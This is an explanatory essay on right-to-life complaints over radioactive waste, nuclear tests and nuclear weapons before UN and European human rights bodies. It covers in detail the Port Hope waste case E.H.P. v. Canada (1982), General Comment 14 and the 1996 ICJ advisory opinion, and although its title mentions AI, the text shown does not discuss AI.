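# Right-to-life challenges to nuclear weapons, nuclear tests and radiation, and what they predict for AI

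## How an individual brings a right-to-life claim against a State

The right to life in international human rights law requires a government not to kill people without lawful justification and to take reasonable steps to protect people from threats to their lives. Between 1980 and 2006, people living near radioactive waste, nuclear test sites and missile bases invoked this right against their own States before international human rights bodies. Almost all of them lost, most at a preliminary stage, before anyone had decided whether the State had endangered their lives. The way such complaints work explains much of this, and the way radiation causes disease explains some of it.

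### The right, and the two duties behind it

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), or "the Covenant", had 175 member States in March 2026 (UN Geneva, 2026). Its Article 6 recognises every human being's right to life, requires the law to protect that right and forbids the arbitrary taking of life. Most of the rest of the article restricts the death penalty. The UN Human Rights Committee ("the Committee"), a body of 18 independent experts, supervises the treaty and interprets "arbitrary" broadly. Under its *General comment No. 36 (2018) on article 6* (2018), a killing that national law permits can still be arbitrary if it was unjust, unpredictable, unnecessary or disproportionate.

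Europe has its own treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg ("the European Court") applies. Article 2 of the Convention also requires the law to protect life, and it prohibits intentional killing with two exceptions: carrying out a death sentence, and using force that is absolutely necessary to defend someone from violence, make an arrest, prevent an escape or put down a riot. Later protocols have abolished the death penalty almost everywhere in Europe. Neither article mentions weapons, pollution or radiation.

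Lawyers call the duty not to kill a negative obligation and the duty to protect a positive obligation. Venier (2022), in *Positive Obligations under Human Rights Law to Protect against CBRN Risks* (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks), defines positive obligations as duties to take active steps against violations by third parties or against dangerous situations. If soldiers shoot a demonstrator, the complaint concerns the duty not to kill. If a ministry lets a private company dump poison beside a housing estate, the residents have to argue that the State failed to protect them, because no official has killed anyone. Nuclear tests can involve both duties, because the State sets off the explosion and may also have failed to warn, monitor or evacuate the people nearby. Venier lists the arbitrariness of the distinction as one of the persistent difficulties in this area of law.

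A State can satisfy its positive duty to protect life more easily than its negative duty not to take life. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a summary by the Court's registry that does not bind the judges, divides the positive duty into a duty to have adequate regulation and a duty to take practical preventive measures in particular situations. Both require the State to do what is reasonable. For instance, where the danger comes from another person's crimes, the applicant must show that the authorities knew or should have known of a real and immediate risk to identified people and failed to take reasonable steps. The Court will not impose an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities. When State agents use force themselves, however, that force must be strictly necessary.

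The Committee's version requires States to exercise due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats, again without imposing disproportionate burdens on them. That wording dates from 2018, after all the nuclear decisions, but Venier notes that in 1982 the Committee was already asking States for positive action to protect life, including measures against malnutrition and epidemics.

The Committee accepts that a State can violate Article 6 by exposing people to a life-threatening situation, even if they survive it. The European Court has likewise examined claims from people with serious illnesses, including the applicant in *L.C.B. v. United Kingdom* (1998), where it stated that States must take appropriate steps to safeguard lives. Both systems therefore allow a right-to-life claim about a danger that has not yet killed anyone, but it is difficult to get a ruling on one.

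### One complaint through the Committee

Before an individual can bring a complaint against a State under the Covenant, the State must also have joined a separate treaty, the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966). Only 116 States had done so by March 2026, according to UN Geneva. The United States and the United Kingdom have joined the Covenant but not the Optional Protocol, so nobody can bring a communication (the Committee's word for a complaint) against either of them. Servicemen who took part in British nuclear tests had to take their claims to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg instead.

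Suppose a woman lives downwind of a planned nuclear test, in a State that has joined both the Covenant and its Optional Protocol, and believes the fallout will endanger her life. Article 1 of the Optional Protocol requires that she be within that State's jurisdiction and claim to be a victim of a violation by that State. She writes to the UN Human Rights Committee, giving her name, the facts, her evidence and the Covenant articles she relies on. A Committee member acting as special rapporteur decides whether to register the complaint. Under the Committee's current rules of procedure, the State normally has six months from registration to reply to the whole complaint, though it may ask within two months for a separate ruling on admissibility, the preliminary conditions a complaint must meet.

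The condition that takes the most work to meet is exhaustion of domestic remedies. Article 5(2)(b) requires the woman to have used all the remedies available in her own country, which would usually mean asking the national courts to stop the test and appealing if they refuse. The rule gives the State a chance to correct the problem before an international body considers it. The text makes one exception, for remedies that are "unreasonably prolonged". The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 33 on Obligations of States Parties* (2009) says that if the State objects that she has skipped a remedy, it should name one that was both available and effective. If the Committee rejects her claim on this ground, its rules allow her to resubmit it once the reason for the rejection no longer applies.

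Article 5(2)(a) stops the Committee from considering a matter that another international body is examining. If the woman already has an application pending in Strasbourg about the same test, the Committee must decline to consider her complaint. As worded, the bar does not cover proceedings that have finished.

A complaint takes time to decide, and a nuclear test may be only weeks away. The Committee can therefore request interim measures, which ask the State to hold off while the complaint is pending. At the time of the nuclear cases, the Committee's rule only let it tell the State whether it thought such measures "may be desirable" to avoid irreparable damage to the victim. By 2009 the Committee took a stricter view, that failing to comply is incompatible with the State's obligation to respect the procedure in good faith. Its usual examples of cases for interim measures are executions and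 deportations, where the person at risk is identified and the State has often set a date.

Without interim measures, the test would probably happen before the Committee decided the woman's complaint. UN Geneva (2026) reported that the complaints ready for the March 2026 session had arrived between 2017 and 2025, and that a shortage of UN money had forced the Committee to cancel its previous session.

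The Committee examines complaints in closed meetings and almost entirely on paper. If the State does not answer, the Committee may accept the woman's allegations as true so long as the circumstances support them. It must decide whether the complaint is admissible before it considers the merits, that is, whether the State violated her rights. Each decision needs a simple majority. Admissibility is the greater obstacle for complainants. According to ReliefWeb, of the 51 communications before the Committee at its July 2025 session, it discontinued 13, rejected 12 as inadmissible and decided 26 on the merits, finding violations in 25 of those. One session is a small sample, and cases that reach the merits are presumably stronger to begin with.

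If she won, she would receive a document called Views. In General Comment No. 33, the Committee accepts that it is not a court as such, but it describes its Views as an "authoritative determination" by the body that the Covenant charges with interpreting it. When the Committee finds a violation, it sets out a remedy and asks the State to report within 180 days on what it has done. Another special rapporteur then presses for compliance. The only means of enforcement are this pressure and publicity. Some States have rejected Views outright, and most States have no legislation that gives Views effect in national law.

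### Strasbourg before 1998

The European Court's judgments bind the State concerned, but for most of the period in which the nuclear cases were brought, individuals could not take a case to the Court directly. They had to complain to the European Commission of Human Rights ("the Commission"). The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to Protocol No. 11* (1994) traces this arrangement to the drafting of the Convention in 1949 and 1950, when several governments opposed having a court and others feared that frivolous or politically motivated litigation would overwhelm it.

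The Commission first decided whether an application was admissible. If it was, the Commission established the facts, tried to broker a settlement and, if that failed, gave an opinion on whether the State had breached the Convention. The Commission or a State concerned could then refer the case to the Court for a binding judgment. If nobody did, the Committee of Ministers, a body of government representatives, made the final decision. Applicants originally could not refer a case themselves, although a protocol of the early 1990s relaxed this rule for States that accepted it. If the Commission declared an application inadmissible, the applicant could not take it any further in Strasbourg.

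The system was also slow. Registered applications rose from 404 in 1981 to 2,037 in 1993, and by 1994 a case that went through every stage took more than five years on average. On 1 November 1998, a single full-time Court to which individuals could apply directly replaced both bodies.

### Victims, and complaints on everyone's behalf

Both systems accept complaints only from victims and refuse an *actio popularis*, a complaint brought in the general interest rather than over the complainant's own harm. In *Shirin Aumeeruddy-Cziffra and 19 other Mauritian women v. Mauritius* (1981), the UN Human Rights Committee said that a person who has not yet suffered from a law or practice must show that her risk of being affected is "more than a theoretical possibility". It conceded that how concretely to apply this test is a matter of degree. Twenty women had complained about laws that took away the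 secure residence status of foreign husbands but not of foreign wives. The Committee accepted the three who had foreign husbands as victims because the laws had already made their family life precarious, even though Mauritius had not deported or formally refused residence to any of the husbands. It turned down the other seventeen, who were unmarried.

The European Court of Human Rights applies a stricter test to future harm. In principle, it rules on violations after they have happened. The Court's *Article 34 Potential victims* (2026) describes the exceptions as highly exceptional. An applicant must bring reasonable and convincing evidence that a violation affecting her personally is likely, and suspicion or conjecture is not enough. The classic example is a man facing extradition to a country where he runs a real risk of inhuman treatment. In that case, the State has singled out one person,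 and the harm would follow from one identifiable act.

The bar rests partly on the text of both treaties, which refer to victims, and partly on the role of courts. If anyone could challenge any policy, an international body would end up reviewing legislation in the abstract, at the request of people with no particular stake in it. But the bar makes it hard for individuals to bring a claim when a danger threatens everybody. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), a climate case, the Court declined to treat everyone with a legitimate interest in ending the danger as a potential victim, because that could cover virtually anybody. It required individuals to show an especially intense exposure and a pressing need for individual protection. None of the individual applicants met that test, but the Court allowed their association to proceed.

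The Committee can also address dangers to everyone through general comments, which UNHCR's *General Comments/Recommendations* (2019) describes as the treaty committees' interpretation of the content of human rights provisions. A general comment is addressed to every State party to the Covenant and gives nobody a remedy. Unlike a decision on a complaint, which settles only one dispute, it does not require a victim, a respondent State, evidence about a particular place or exhausted domestic remedies. The Committee could therefore condemn nuclear weapons in General Comment 14 (1984) and still reject individuals' complaints about them without formally contradicting itself.

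### Dose, delay and the missing signature

Biology makes it hard for people exposed to radiation to prove victim status. Ionising radiation carries enough energy to break chemical bonds in living tissue, including those in DNA. Dose measures how much of that energy the body absorbs. The millisievert (mSv) is a unit of dose weighted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. Natural sources such as radon gas and cosmic rays give an average person between 2 and 3 mSv a year, and the usual limit for members of the public is 1 mSv a year on top of that. A CT scan of the abdomen delivers roughly 10 mSv.

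Doses of around 1,000 mSv or more in a short time kill enough cells to cause radiation sickness within hours or weeks, and the cause is then seldom in doubt. At lower doses the main worry is cancer, because a cell can survive with damaged DNA and its descendants may grow into a tumour years later. A higher dose raises the chance of cancer but not its severity. Regulators generally assume that this chance rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold, but below about 100 mSv the increase is so small compared with the ordinary cancer rate that researchers struggle to measure it. Even a tiny risk to each person can still lead to deaths if a large population is exposed.

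The delay between exposure and disease is called latency. Leukaemia can appear about two years after exposure. Solid tumours, such as lung or breast cancer, usually take ten years or more, and the added risk can last for life.

Doctors usually cannot tell a cancer caused by radiation from any other. Suppose 100 people in a district would have developed a certain cancer anyway, and fallout adds ten more. An epidemiologist might or might not notice the increase, because chance alone often moves such a number by ten. Even if she is sure of the increase, no laboratory test will show which ten of the 110 cases the fallout caused.

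A complainant who files before she falls ill can show only a risk, while one who files afterwards has an illness that could have had another cause. The European Court of Human Rights faced a similar problem of delay in *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), a case about workers exposed to asbestos at a government-run ship repair yard. The Court found that Article 2 did not apply to former workers whose present conditions were neither life-threatening nor an inevitable precursor of the rare cancer that asbestos causes.

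### The cases in order of date

- 1982: *E.H.P. v. Canada*, before the Committee, on radioactive waste at Port Hope, Ontario.
- 1985: *Operation Dismantle v. The Queen*, before the Supreme Court of Canada, on American cruise missile tests over Canada.
- 1993: *E.W. and Others v. the Netherlands*, before the Committee, on the planned deployment of cruise missiles at Woensdrecht.
- 1995: *Tauira and Others v. France*, before the Commission, on French nuclear tests in the Pacific.
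- 1996: *Bordes and Temeharo v. France*, before the Committee, on the same series of tests.
- 1998: *L.C.B. v. United Kingdom*, before the European Court, on leukaemia in the daughter of a serviceman present at British tests.
- 1998: *McGinley and Egan v. United Kingdom*, before the European Court, on test veterans' access to records of their exposure.
- 2006: *Aalbersberg and Others v. the Netherlands*, before the Committee, on Dutch acceptance of the possible use of nuclear weapons.
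- 2025: *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, before the European Court, on illegal dumping and burning of waste.

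## Radioactive waste at Port Hope: E.H.P. v. Canada (1982)

The earliest of these cases began in Port Hope, a town on Lake Ontario about 100 kilometres east of Toronto, where a refinery had left radioactive waste among the houses. The residents complained about waste that was already there and measurable, while later complaints about missiles or planned tests concerned events that might never happen. In that respect the Port Hope claim was one of the strongest nuclear claims, but it still failed before its merits were considered.

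### How the waste got there

The Eldorado mining company opened a plant in Port Hope in the 1930s to extract radium. About a decade later the plant switched to refining uranium, some of which went to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs (Hassan, 2026, *Port Hope's radioactive past fuels pushback against proposed nuclear reactor*). The federal government took over the company in 1944 (Turner, 2025, *Remediation, Sustainability, and Reconciliation*). From then on the State owned the polluter, so the case involved more than a failure to regulate someone else's company.

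Robb (2001), in *International Environmental Law Reports*, reprints the Committee's decision in full. The decision gives the complainant's version of the facts, which the Committee never got as far as checking. By her account, Eldorado Nuclear dumped waste at sites inside the town between 1945 and 1952. Residents who did not know what the material was took it away and used it as fill or to build their houses. Large-scale contamination of homes and other buildings was discovered in 1975.

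The Atomic Energy Control Board, Canada's nuclear regulator at the time, then began a clean-up. Between 1976 and 1980 it moved waste from about 400 locations to sites between 6 and 200 miles away, but those sites later stopped accepting waste from Port Hope. The complainant thought the reasons were political, namely that no other constituency wanted the waste and that the federal government was unwilling to deal with the problem.

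The regulator estimated that about 200,000 tons of waste remained in the town of 10,000 people. It sat in eight "temporary" disposal sites near or directly beside houses, one of them roughly 100 yards from the public swimming pool. The complainant pointed out that large "temporary" sites were still there more than 30 years after the authorities had licensed them. She also alleged that radiation and radon, a radioactive gas that radium gives off as it decays, exceeded the safety levels the regulator had approved.

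### The complaint and her reasons for not suing

The complainant, whom the Committee identified only as E.H.P., chaired the Port Hope Environmental Group. She wrote to the Committee on 11 April 1980 on behalf of herself and the "present and future generations" of the town, including 129 residents who had authorised her to act for them. She argued that the waste threatened their lives, contrary to Article 6(1) of the Covenant, because excessive exposure to radiation causes cancer and genetic defects. She wanted the Committee to urge Canada to move all the waste to a permanent, properly managed site away from where people lived. She did not ask for compensation.

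Her group had spent five years writing to and meeting officials and legislators, but it had not gone to court. Since complainants must normally exhaust domestic remedies first, she had to explain why suing the federal government would have been futile. She gave three main reasons:

- A court would act only on proof of injury, and low-level radiation takes so long to cause disease that she would find injury very hard to prove.
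- Even if she won, finding a new site would remain the federal government's responsibility. The government already knew this and had not acted, and the regulator had no power to compel it.
- Nobody could sue on behalf of future generations, whose rights the group was also trying to protect.

She added that the waste would stay where it was throughout any litigation, which would be long.

### Canada's answers

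Canada replied in December 1980 that E.H.P. had failed to sue the owners of the sites. Private persons owned seven of the eight sites and Eldorado owned the other. Under Canadian law, the owners were liable for harm that the use of their property caused. The regulator had no legal duty to clean up the sites, and the government had started the clean-up on its own initiative. If E.H.P. proved in court that the radiation threatened life and won an injunction against the owners, the government would "consider the possibility" of helping them comply.

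Canada admitted that such a case could be lengthy, but argued that this would not necessarily make it unreasonably prolonged. It also argued that nobody could say how long the case would take, since E.H.P. had not started it.

The Committee was not yet satisfied, and in April 1982 it asked whether Canada could assure it that the owners would get the help they needed. Canada's reply in July went further than its first but was still qualified. If a court ordered the removal of the soil, the government would offer the owners "every possible assistance". But Canada said a court might require them only to keep people out, for example by putting up better fencing. It said it could not promise help in all circumstances because the question was abstract.

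The Committee also asked whether E.H.P. had to seek a court order against the regulator. Canada still denied that the regulator had any duty to clean up the sites, but said that since she disagreed, she could apply for a writ of mandamus, which compels a public body to perform a legal duty, and have a court decide. Canada was therefore faulting her for not bringing a case that, on its own view of the law, she would have lost.

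Canada added a new legal remedy after she complained. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the country's constitutional bill of rights, came into force on 17 April 1982, two years after her first letter and eight days after the Committee decided to put its questions to Canada. Section 7 protects the right to life. If the government infringes someone's Charter rights, section 24 allows that person to ask a court for whatever remedy the court considers appropriate and just.

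### The ruling

The Committee declared the communication inadmissible on 27 October 1982, two and a half years after the first letter. It gave its reasons in paragraph 8 of the decision, where it first remarked that the case raised "serious issues" about the obligation of States to protect human life. This remark indicates that the Committee regarded long-lived waste near homes as a possible breach of the positive duty under Article 6, although it made no finding against Canada. If it had thought that Article 6 could not cover such a danger, it could have rejected the claim on that ground.

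E.H.P. had standing to complain for herself and for the residents who had specifically authorised her, which left out the great majority of the town's living population and the unborn. The Committee did not ask her to show that anyone was ill or what dose any of the 130 people had received. A year earlier, in the case of the Mauritian wives, it had required people not yet affected by a law or practice to show that their risk was more than theoretical, but it did not openly apply that test here. The decision is therefore useful to later complainants who live close to a hazard, though it has limited value as a precedent on victim status because the Committee did not discuss the point.

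Her claim failed because the Committee thought that she could have used the following remedies:

- against the seven private owners, a suit for a mandatory injunction, which is a court order to do something and not merely to stop doing it;
- against Eldorado, the Crown or both, a suit for compensation and a mandatory injunction;
- against the regulator, a writ of mandamus, or a declaration and an injunction, to settle whether it had a legal duty to act.

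The Committee could not conclude that these remedies would take unreasonably long. It then noted that she "could now also invoke" the Charter.

### Complaints on behalf of people not yet born

Canada argued that Article 1 of the Optional Protocol gives nobody the right to complain on behalf of future generations. The text favours that reading, since it refers to individuals who claim to be victims. The Committee said it did not need to decide the question because E.H.P. could complain for herself and for others who were alive. It treated her reference to future generations as an "expression of concern" that put the importance of the matter into perspective.

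But radium, one of the main contaminants at Port Hope, takes about 1,600 years to lose half its radioactivity. If the waste stayed in place, most of the people it could ever expose had not yet been born in 1980.

The Committee treated future generations as a concern and not as complainants. This probably did not affect what E.H.P. could have won. Removing the waste would have protected the living and the unborn alike, so the 130 complainants could ask for everything that future residents needed. The Committee's approach did weaken her answer on domestic remedies. She had said that no Canadian court would hear a suit for future generations. If that was correct, the Committee could hardly reject a complaint in their name because they had not sued in Canada first. Since future generations were not complainants, the Committee did not have to deal with this argument.

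The question is harder to avoid when the danger will arise only after everyone now alive has died. Suppose a government seals waste in a vault that engineers expect to leak in 300 years. No living neighbour could claim to be a victim of the leak. The argument for allowing a complaint anyway is that the harm is foreseeable and somebody will almost certainly live nearby, even if nobody can yet say who. The objection is that unborn people cannot authorise a representative, and self-appointed representatives may disagree about what is good for them. One might want the vault sealed for ever, while another might want it left open so that a later generation could move the waste.

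The Committee has since described environmental degradation as a threat to present and future generations, in its 2018 general comment on the right to life. The comment gives States guidance on their duties, but it does not give future generations a way to bring complaints.

### Could a court have moved the waste?

E.H.P.'s argument about proving injury was weaker than it looks. She wanted an order to remove a continuing danger, so the delay between exposure and illness was less of a problem than it would be for someone seeking damages for a cancer. On Canada's own account, she would have had to prove that the radiation levels at the sites threatened life, not that a particular person was already ill. Readings above the regulator's limits would have been good evidence of that, though Canada denied that the sites were hazardous at all.

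Her argument that winning would not produce a new site was much stronger. The eight sites held an average of 25,000 tons each. A private owner ordered to remove that much radioactive soil would have needed a licensed place to put it, and the places that had taken Port Hope's waste before were now closed to it. Canada offered assistance and told the Committee that it was trying to find a site, but it did not guarantee that one would exist.

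The Committee also overstated Canada's offer of help. According to paragraph 8, the government "would then offer the owners every possible assistance" in complying with a court order. Canada had said this only about an order to remove the soil, and had declined to promise that it would help in every case. If a court had ordered only fencing, E.H.P. would have won her case without getting the waste removed.

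An order against the regulator would have faced a similar difficulty. E.H.P. would first have had to establish a duty that Canada denied. Even then, by her account, the regulator could not have made the federal or provincial governments provide land.

The suit against Eldorado was a more realistic option. The State owned the company, and Canada accepted that she could sue the Crown alongside it or instead of it. If a court had ordered the waste removed, the federal government could not easily have evaded the order by saying it had nowhere to put the waste. Eldorado owned only one of the eight sites, but a win there would have pressured the government to find somewhere to put the waste from the others.

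The Charter was the only remedy on the list that clearly allowed her to challenge the federal government's own failure to act. But it was only six months old when the Committee ruled, and nobody knew whether section 7 could require a government to act as well as to refrain from acting. Three years later, the Supreme Court of Canada struck out a section 7 claim about cruise missile tests as too speculative, though waste in the ground would have been easier to prove than a higher risk of nuclear war. The Committee mentioned the Charter only after finding that E.H.P. had not exhausted the other remedies, so the ruling does not depend on it. Apart from the Charter, however, the list contains little that could have made the government provide a site.

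The Committee still had good reasons for caution. The parties disagreed about whether the radiation was dangerous, and the Committee, which works almost entirely from written submissions, was badly placed to settle that. A Canadian judge could have heard experts and ordered measurements. E.H.P. had also not tried any court action. A single refusal from a Canadian court would have been stronger evidence than her prediction, and the decision did not prevent her from returning to the Committee with it.

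It was defensible to require her to try at least one case, most obviously against Eldorado. The ruling is less convincing if it meant that the remedies could have achieved what she asked for, because the decision does not record Canada citing any case in which a court had ordered the removal of waste on this scale.

### The clean-up, 1982 to 2026

The federal government did not reach an agreement on a permanent solution until March 2001, more than 18 years after the Committee's decision. The Port Hope Area Initiative's *How Did We Get Here?* (2026), the federal clean-up programme's own history, credits a residents' liaison group, formed in 1989, with much of the groundwork. E.H.P. had wanted the waste taken far away, but the agreement with Port Hope and its neighbouring municipalities provided for moving it from people's gardens to long-term storage facilities in the area. That outcome gives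 some support to her claim that the real obstacle was the lack of anywhere to send the waste.

Progress after 2001 was also slow. Turner dates an environmental assessment to 2007, a licence to 2012 and work on the main Port Hope sites from 2018. The government originally planned a ten-year project costing C$260 million. It committed C$1.28 billion in 2012 and raised this to C$2.6 billion in 2022, according to the Port Hope Area Initiative's *Schedule & Budget*. Even allowing for inflation, this is several times the first estimate. By June 2025, the programme had committed C$1.6 billion of the total, according to the Initiative's *Town Hall Questions Answered* (2025).

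One reason for the cost is that there was far more waste than the 200,000 tons in the complaint. The Government of Canada's *Port Hope Area Initiative* (2016) put the total for Port Hope and neighbouring Clarington at 1.7 million cubic metres. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited's *Corporate Plan Summary 2026-27 to 2030-31* (2026) put it at roughly 2.7 million cubic metres, including contaminated soil. Waste had spread well beyond the eight sites that E.H.P. complained about, on the wind, in spills from trucks and in loads of fill.

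In June 2026, the Port Hope Area Initiative reported that contractors had finished 16 of 19 major sites in Port Hope and would finish the rest by 2027. Private land is further behind. The programme had tested almost 6,000 properties, found waste at more than 1,200 residential properties and road allowances, and cleared close to 400 of them. These figures do not quite match those of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, which says about 1,200 private properties still need to be cleaned. The programme expects to finish in 2032, fifty years after the Committee's decision. A lawsuit begun in 1980 could have taken decades and still ended before the clean-up did, although nobody can say whether it would have got the waste moved sooner.

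Some of the waste may never be removed. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories, the contractor, has asked the nuclear regulator to relax the limit for arsenic, another contaminant from the refinery. Fewer properties would then need work, and the municipal council unanimously supported the change in October 2024. Owners can also choose to leave waste under mature trees or landscaping and deal with it later, on terms that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited has published.

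### What the health studies found

Canada told the Committee that it did not consider the eight sites a danger to life. Its nuclear regulator, now the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, has since reached a similar conclusion about the town as a whole. The regulator's *Understanding Health Studies and Risk Assessments Conducted in the Port Hope Community* (2009) reviewed more than thirty environmental studies and thirteen epidemiological ones. An accompanying summary, *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2009), reports that the town's nuclear industry had caused no adverse health effects and was unlikely to cause any. The regulator estimated that residents took in between 0.6 and 3.2 micrograms of uranium a day, close to the Ontario average and about a tenth of the World Health Organization's tolerable intake.

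This is substantial evidence that the waste did not cause a large increase in disease. It is weaker evidence that the waste harmed nobody, because Port Hope is small. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 10,000 residents had received an extra 1 mSv a year for 50 years, or 50 mSv in total. On a common estimate, 100 mSv causes cancer in about one person in a hundred, so 50 mSv would cause about 50 extra cancers in the town. Around 4,000 of the residents would develop cancer anyway, and chance could easily move that number by 50 in either direction, so a study of the town could miss the extra cases.

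The regulator was also assessing a problem that had partly developed under its predecessor, and some residents did not accept its assurances. They paid for their own tests, which found elevated uranium in a small sample of former nuclear workers and other townspeople, according to the Electricity Forum's *Port Hope residents release nuclear report*. Elevated uranium is evidence of exposure but not of illness. The residents asked for a full study by Health Canada, the federal health department. One of their leaders, Faye More, grew up in a house built with contaminated material and later raised a family in another. In 2026 she was campaigning against Ontario's plan for a very large nuclear power station in Port Hope, and she told Hassan that the community had felt "invisible for about 80 years".

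If the Committee had admitted the complaint in 1982, E.H.P. might therefore still have lost. She could have pointed to readings above the official limits and to waste that Canada had left in "temporary" sites for decades. Canada could have replied that it was already cleaning up and that nobody had shown the waste was making people ill. The Committee would have had to decide whether a State breaches its duty to protect life when it leaves people exposed to a risk that is real but too small to detect in a town the size of Port Hope.

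## General Comment 14 (1984) and what became of it

The Committee never decided whether the waste at Port Hope endangered life, because E.H.P. had not sued anyone in Canada. Two years later it addressed nuclear weapons in a short general comment, which required no complainant. General Comment 14 is the Committee's most sweeping condemnation of nuclear weapons, but it has less legal content than its language suggests. People who complained about missiles and nuclear tests later relied on it.

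### The text, paragraph by paragraph

The Committee had already touched on the subject in General Comment 6, its first on the right to life, adopted on 27 July 1982. The page-and-a-half text dealt with war, disappearances and the death penalty. In it, the Committee wrote that States have a supreme duty to prevent wars, and singled out the danger of "thermonuclear war". In 1984, General Comment 14 addressed nuclear weapons themselves.

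The UN Human Rights Committee's *Nuclear weapons and the right to life* (1984), General Comment 14, has seven paragraphs. The first two restate the 1982 text's points that the right to life is the supreme right, that States may not suspend it even in a public emergency, and that war still kills thousands of innocent people every year.

In paragraph 3 the Committee noted that governments from every region had told the UN General Assembly of their growing concern about weapons of mass destruction, which threaten life and absorb money that poor countries in particular need for development. In paragraph 4 the Committee said that it shared this concern. It described as "evident" that designing, testing, manufacturing, possessing and deploying such weapons are "among the greatest threats to the right to life" that humanity faces, and added that human or mechanical error could set the weapons off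 even without a war. Paragraph 5 concerns the suspicion and fear that the threat creates between States.

In paragraph 6, the most quoted, the Committee said that making, testing, possessing, deploying and using nuclear weapons "should be prohibited and recognized as crimes against humanity". In paragraph 7 it called on all States, including those not party to the Covenant, to rid the world of "this menace".

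Most of the comment either states facts or makes appeals. Paragraphs 3 to 5 describe a danger. Paragraph 6 has the form of a legal rule, but "should be prohibited" implies that the law does not yet prohibit the conduct. In lawyers' terms, the paragraph describes the law as it ought to be rather than the law as it is. The appeal in paragraph 7 cannot be an interpretation of the Covenant either, at least for States that had not joined it, which in 1984 included the United States and China.

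General Comment 14's only statements of existing law are the general ones at the start, about the right to life as the supreme right and the duty to prevent war. The Committee did not say that possessing a nuclear weapon violates the Covenant, or what a State with such weapons must do to comply. A complainant could try to combine the opening statements with paragraph 4 to argue that a State that deploys nuclear weapons breaches Article 6, because States must protect life and these weapons are among the greatest threats to it, but the Committee did not draw that conclusion.

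### Adoption and reception

The UN Human Rights Committee adopted *CCPR General Comment No. 14* (1984) on 2 November 1984. The UN library's record of the Committee's *General comments under article 40, paragraph 4, of the Covenant* (1984) places the adoption at the 563rd meeting on that day. The Secretary-General gave the same date in a note passing the text on to governments, in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Human Rights Committee* (1984). The UN refugee agency's Refworld database wrongly dates the comment 9 November, probably because the Secretary-General's note carries that date.

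The Committee adopts general comments by consensus, and the French and Austrian experts came close to blocking General Comment 14 before eventually joining the consensus. Clark (2018), in *The Human Rights Committee, the Right to Life and Nuclear Weapons*, draws this account from the standard commentary on the Covenant by the Austrian lawyer Manfred Nowak, but does not give the experts' reasons. National interest does not obviously explain both positions, since members sit as independent experts and only France had nuclear weapons.

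The UN Human Rights Committee kept promoting the text. Its chairman, Andreas Mavrommatis, quoted the passage on crimes against humanity in his *Letter dated 9 April 1986 from the Chairman* (1986), written for the International Year of Peace, and asked the Secretary-General to send both general comments to every UN member. In 2010, the Committee's guidelines for States' reports still referred to General Comment 14 under the right to life.

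Lawyers who campaign against nuclear weapons have praised General Comment 14 more for its spirit than for its legal content. In *The Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons Violates the Right to Life*, Ware quotes John Burroughs of the International Association of Lawyers Against Nuclear Arms (IALANA) calling it a "clarion call" and contrasting it with the "sober legal assessment" that replaced it in 2018. Clark, who later worked on a disarmament case for the Marshall Islands, describes its paragraphs as "suggestions". The first international court that could have used it did not mention it.

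### The International Court of Justice in 1996

That court was the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. According to a British filing to the Court in June 1995, IALANA had lobbied for a ruling since 1989, when it appealed to governments to seek one through the General Assembly. The World Health Organization asked the Court a question first, but the Court declined to answer because the question lay outside the organisation's field. The General Assembly made its own request on 15 December 1994 (Embassy of Malaysia, 1995), asking whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance.

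The Court answered the legal question on 8 July 1996 in an advisory opinion, which does not bind States. Philippe Sands, counsel for Solomon Islands, had cited General Comment 14 in his argument.

In paragraph 24 of the opinion, the Court set out the dispute about the right to life. Some States argued that any use of nuclear weapons would violate Article 6 of the Covenant. Others replied that the Covenant does not mention war or weapons, that nobody had meant it to regulate nuclear arms, and that it protects people in peacetime while a separate body of law governs killing in war.

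In paragraph 25, the Court accepted part of each side's argument. It held that the Covenant still applies in wartime, so the right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life applies in hostilities too. But it also held that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary, because it is the *lex specialis*, the more specific law that guides or displaces a general rule on the same subject. Whether a death from a particular weapon in war breaches Article 6 therefore cannot be deduced from the Covenant alone.

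The law of armed conflict forbids attacks that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, and attacks that would kill civilians out of proportion to the military gain. A State that fired a nuclear missile at a city would almost certainly break those rules, so the deaths would also be arbitrary under Article 6. A nuclear torpedo fired at a warship in mid-ocean might kill only sailors, and if the law of armed conflict allowed the attack, Article 6 would not forbid it. On this approach, the right to life adds little to the rules of war, though it may give victims somewhere to complain. Clark notes that lawyers still argue about how far the law of armed conflict, as the more specific law, displaces Article 6.

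Paragraph 25 concerns hostilities. The Court did not hold that the law of armed conflict governs a nuclear test, a waste dump or a missile in its silo in peacetime. The people who brought the nuclear complaints were mostly worried about these things, and paragraph 25 did not bar their complaints.

On the main question, the Court concluded that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but that it could not say definitively whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a State's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote decided the matter. Three of the seven who voted against the conclusion did so because they thought nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance, so a majority of the bench accepted at least that their threat or use would generally be unlawful.

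Two of the Court's other findings matter for General Comment 14. By eleven votes to three, it found no comprehensive and universal ban on the threat or use of nuclear weapons as such, in treaties or in custom. That confirms that the Committee's phrase "should be prohibited" proposed a ban and did not describe existing law. The Court also found unanimously that States must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion. When the Marshall Islands later tried to enforce that duty, the Court rejected the case by a bare majority on procedural grounds, which Clark calls "frankly incoherent".

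### Rewriting the comment, 2015 to 2018

In March 2015 the Committee decided to write a new general comment on the whole of Article 6. Its first rapporteurs, the members in charge of drafting, were the human rights lawyers Sir Nigel Rodley of Britain and Yuval Shany of Israel. The new text would replace both earlier comments, so the Committee had to decide what to keep from the 1984 condemnation.

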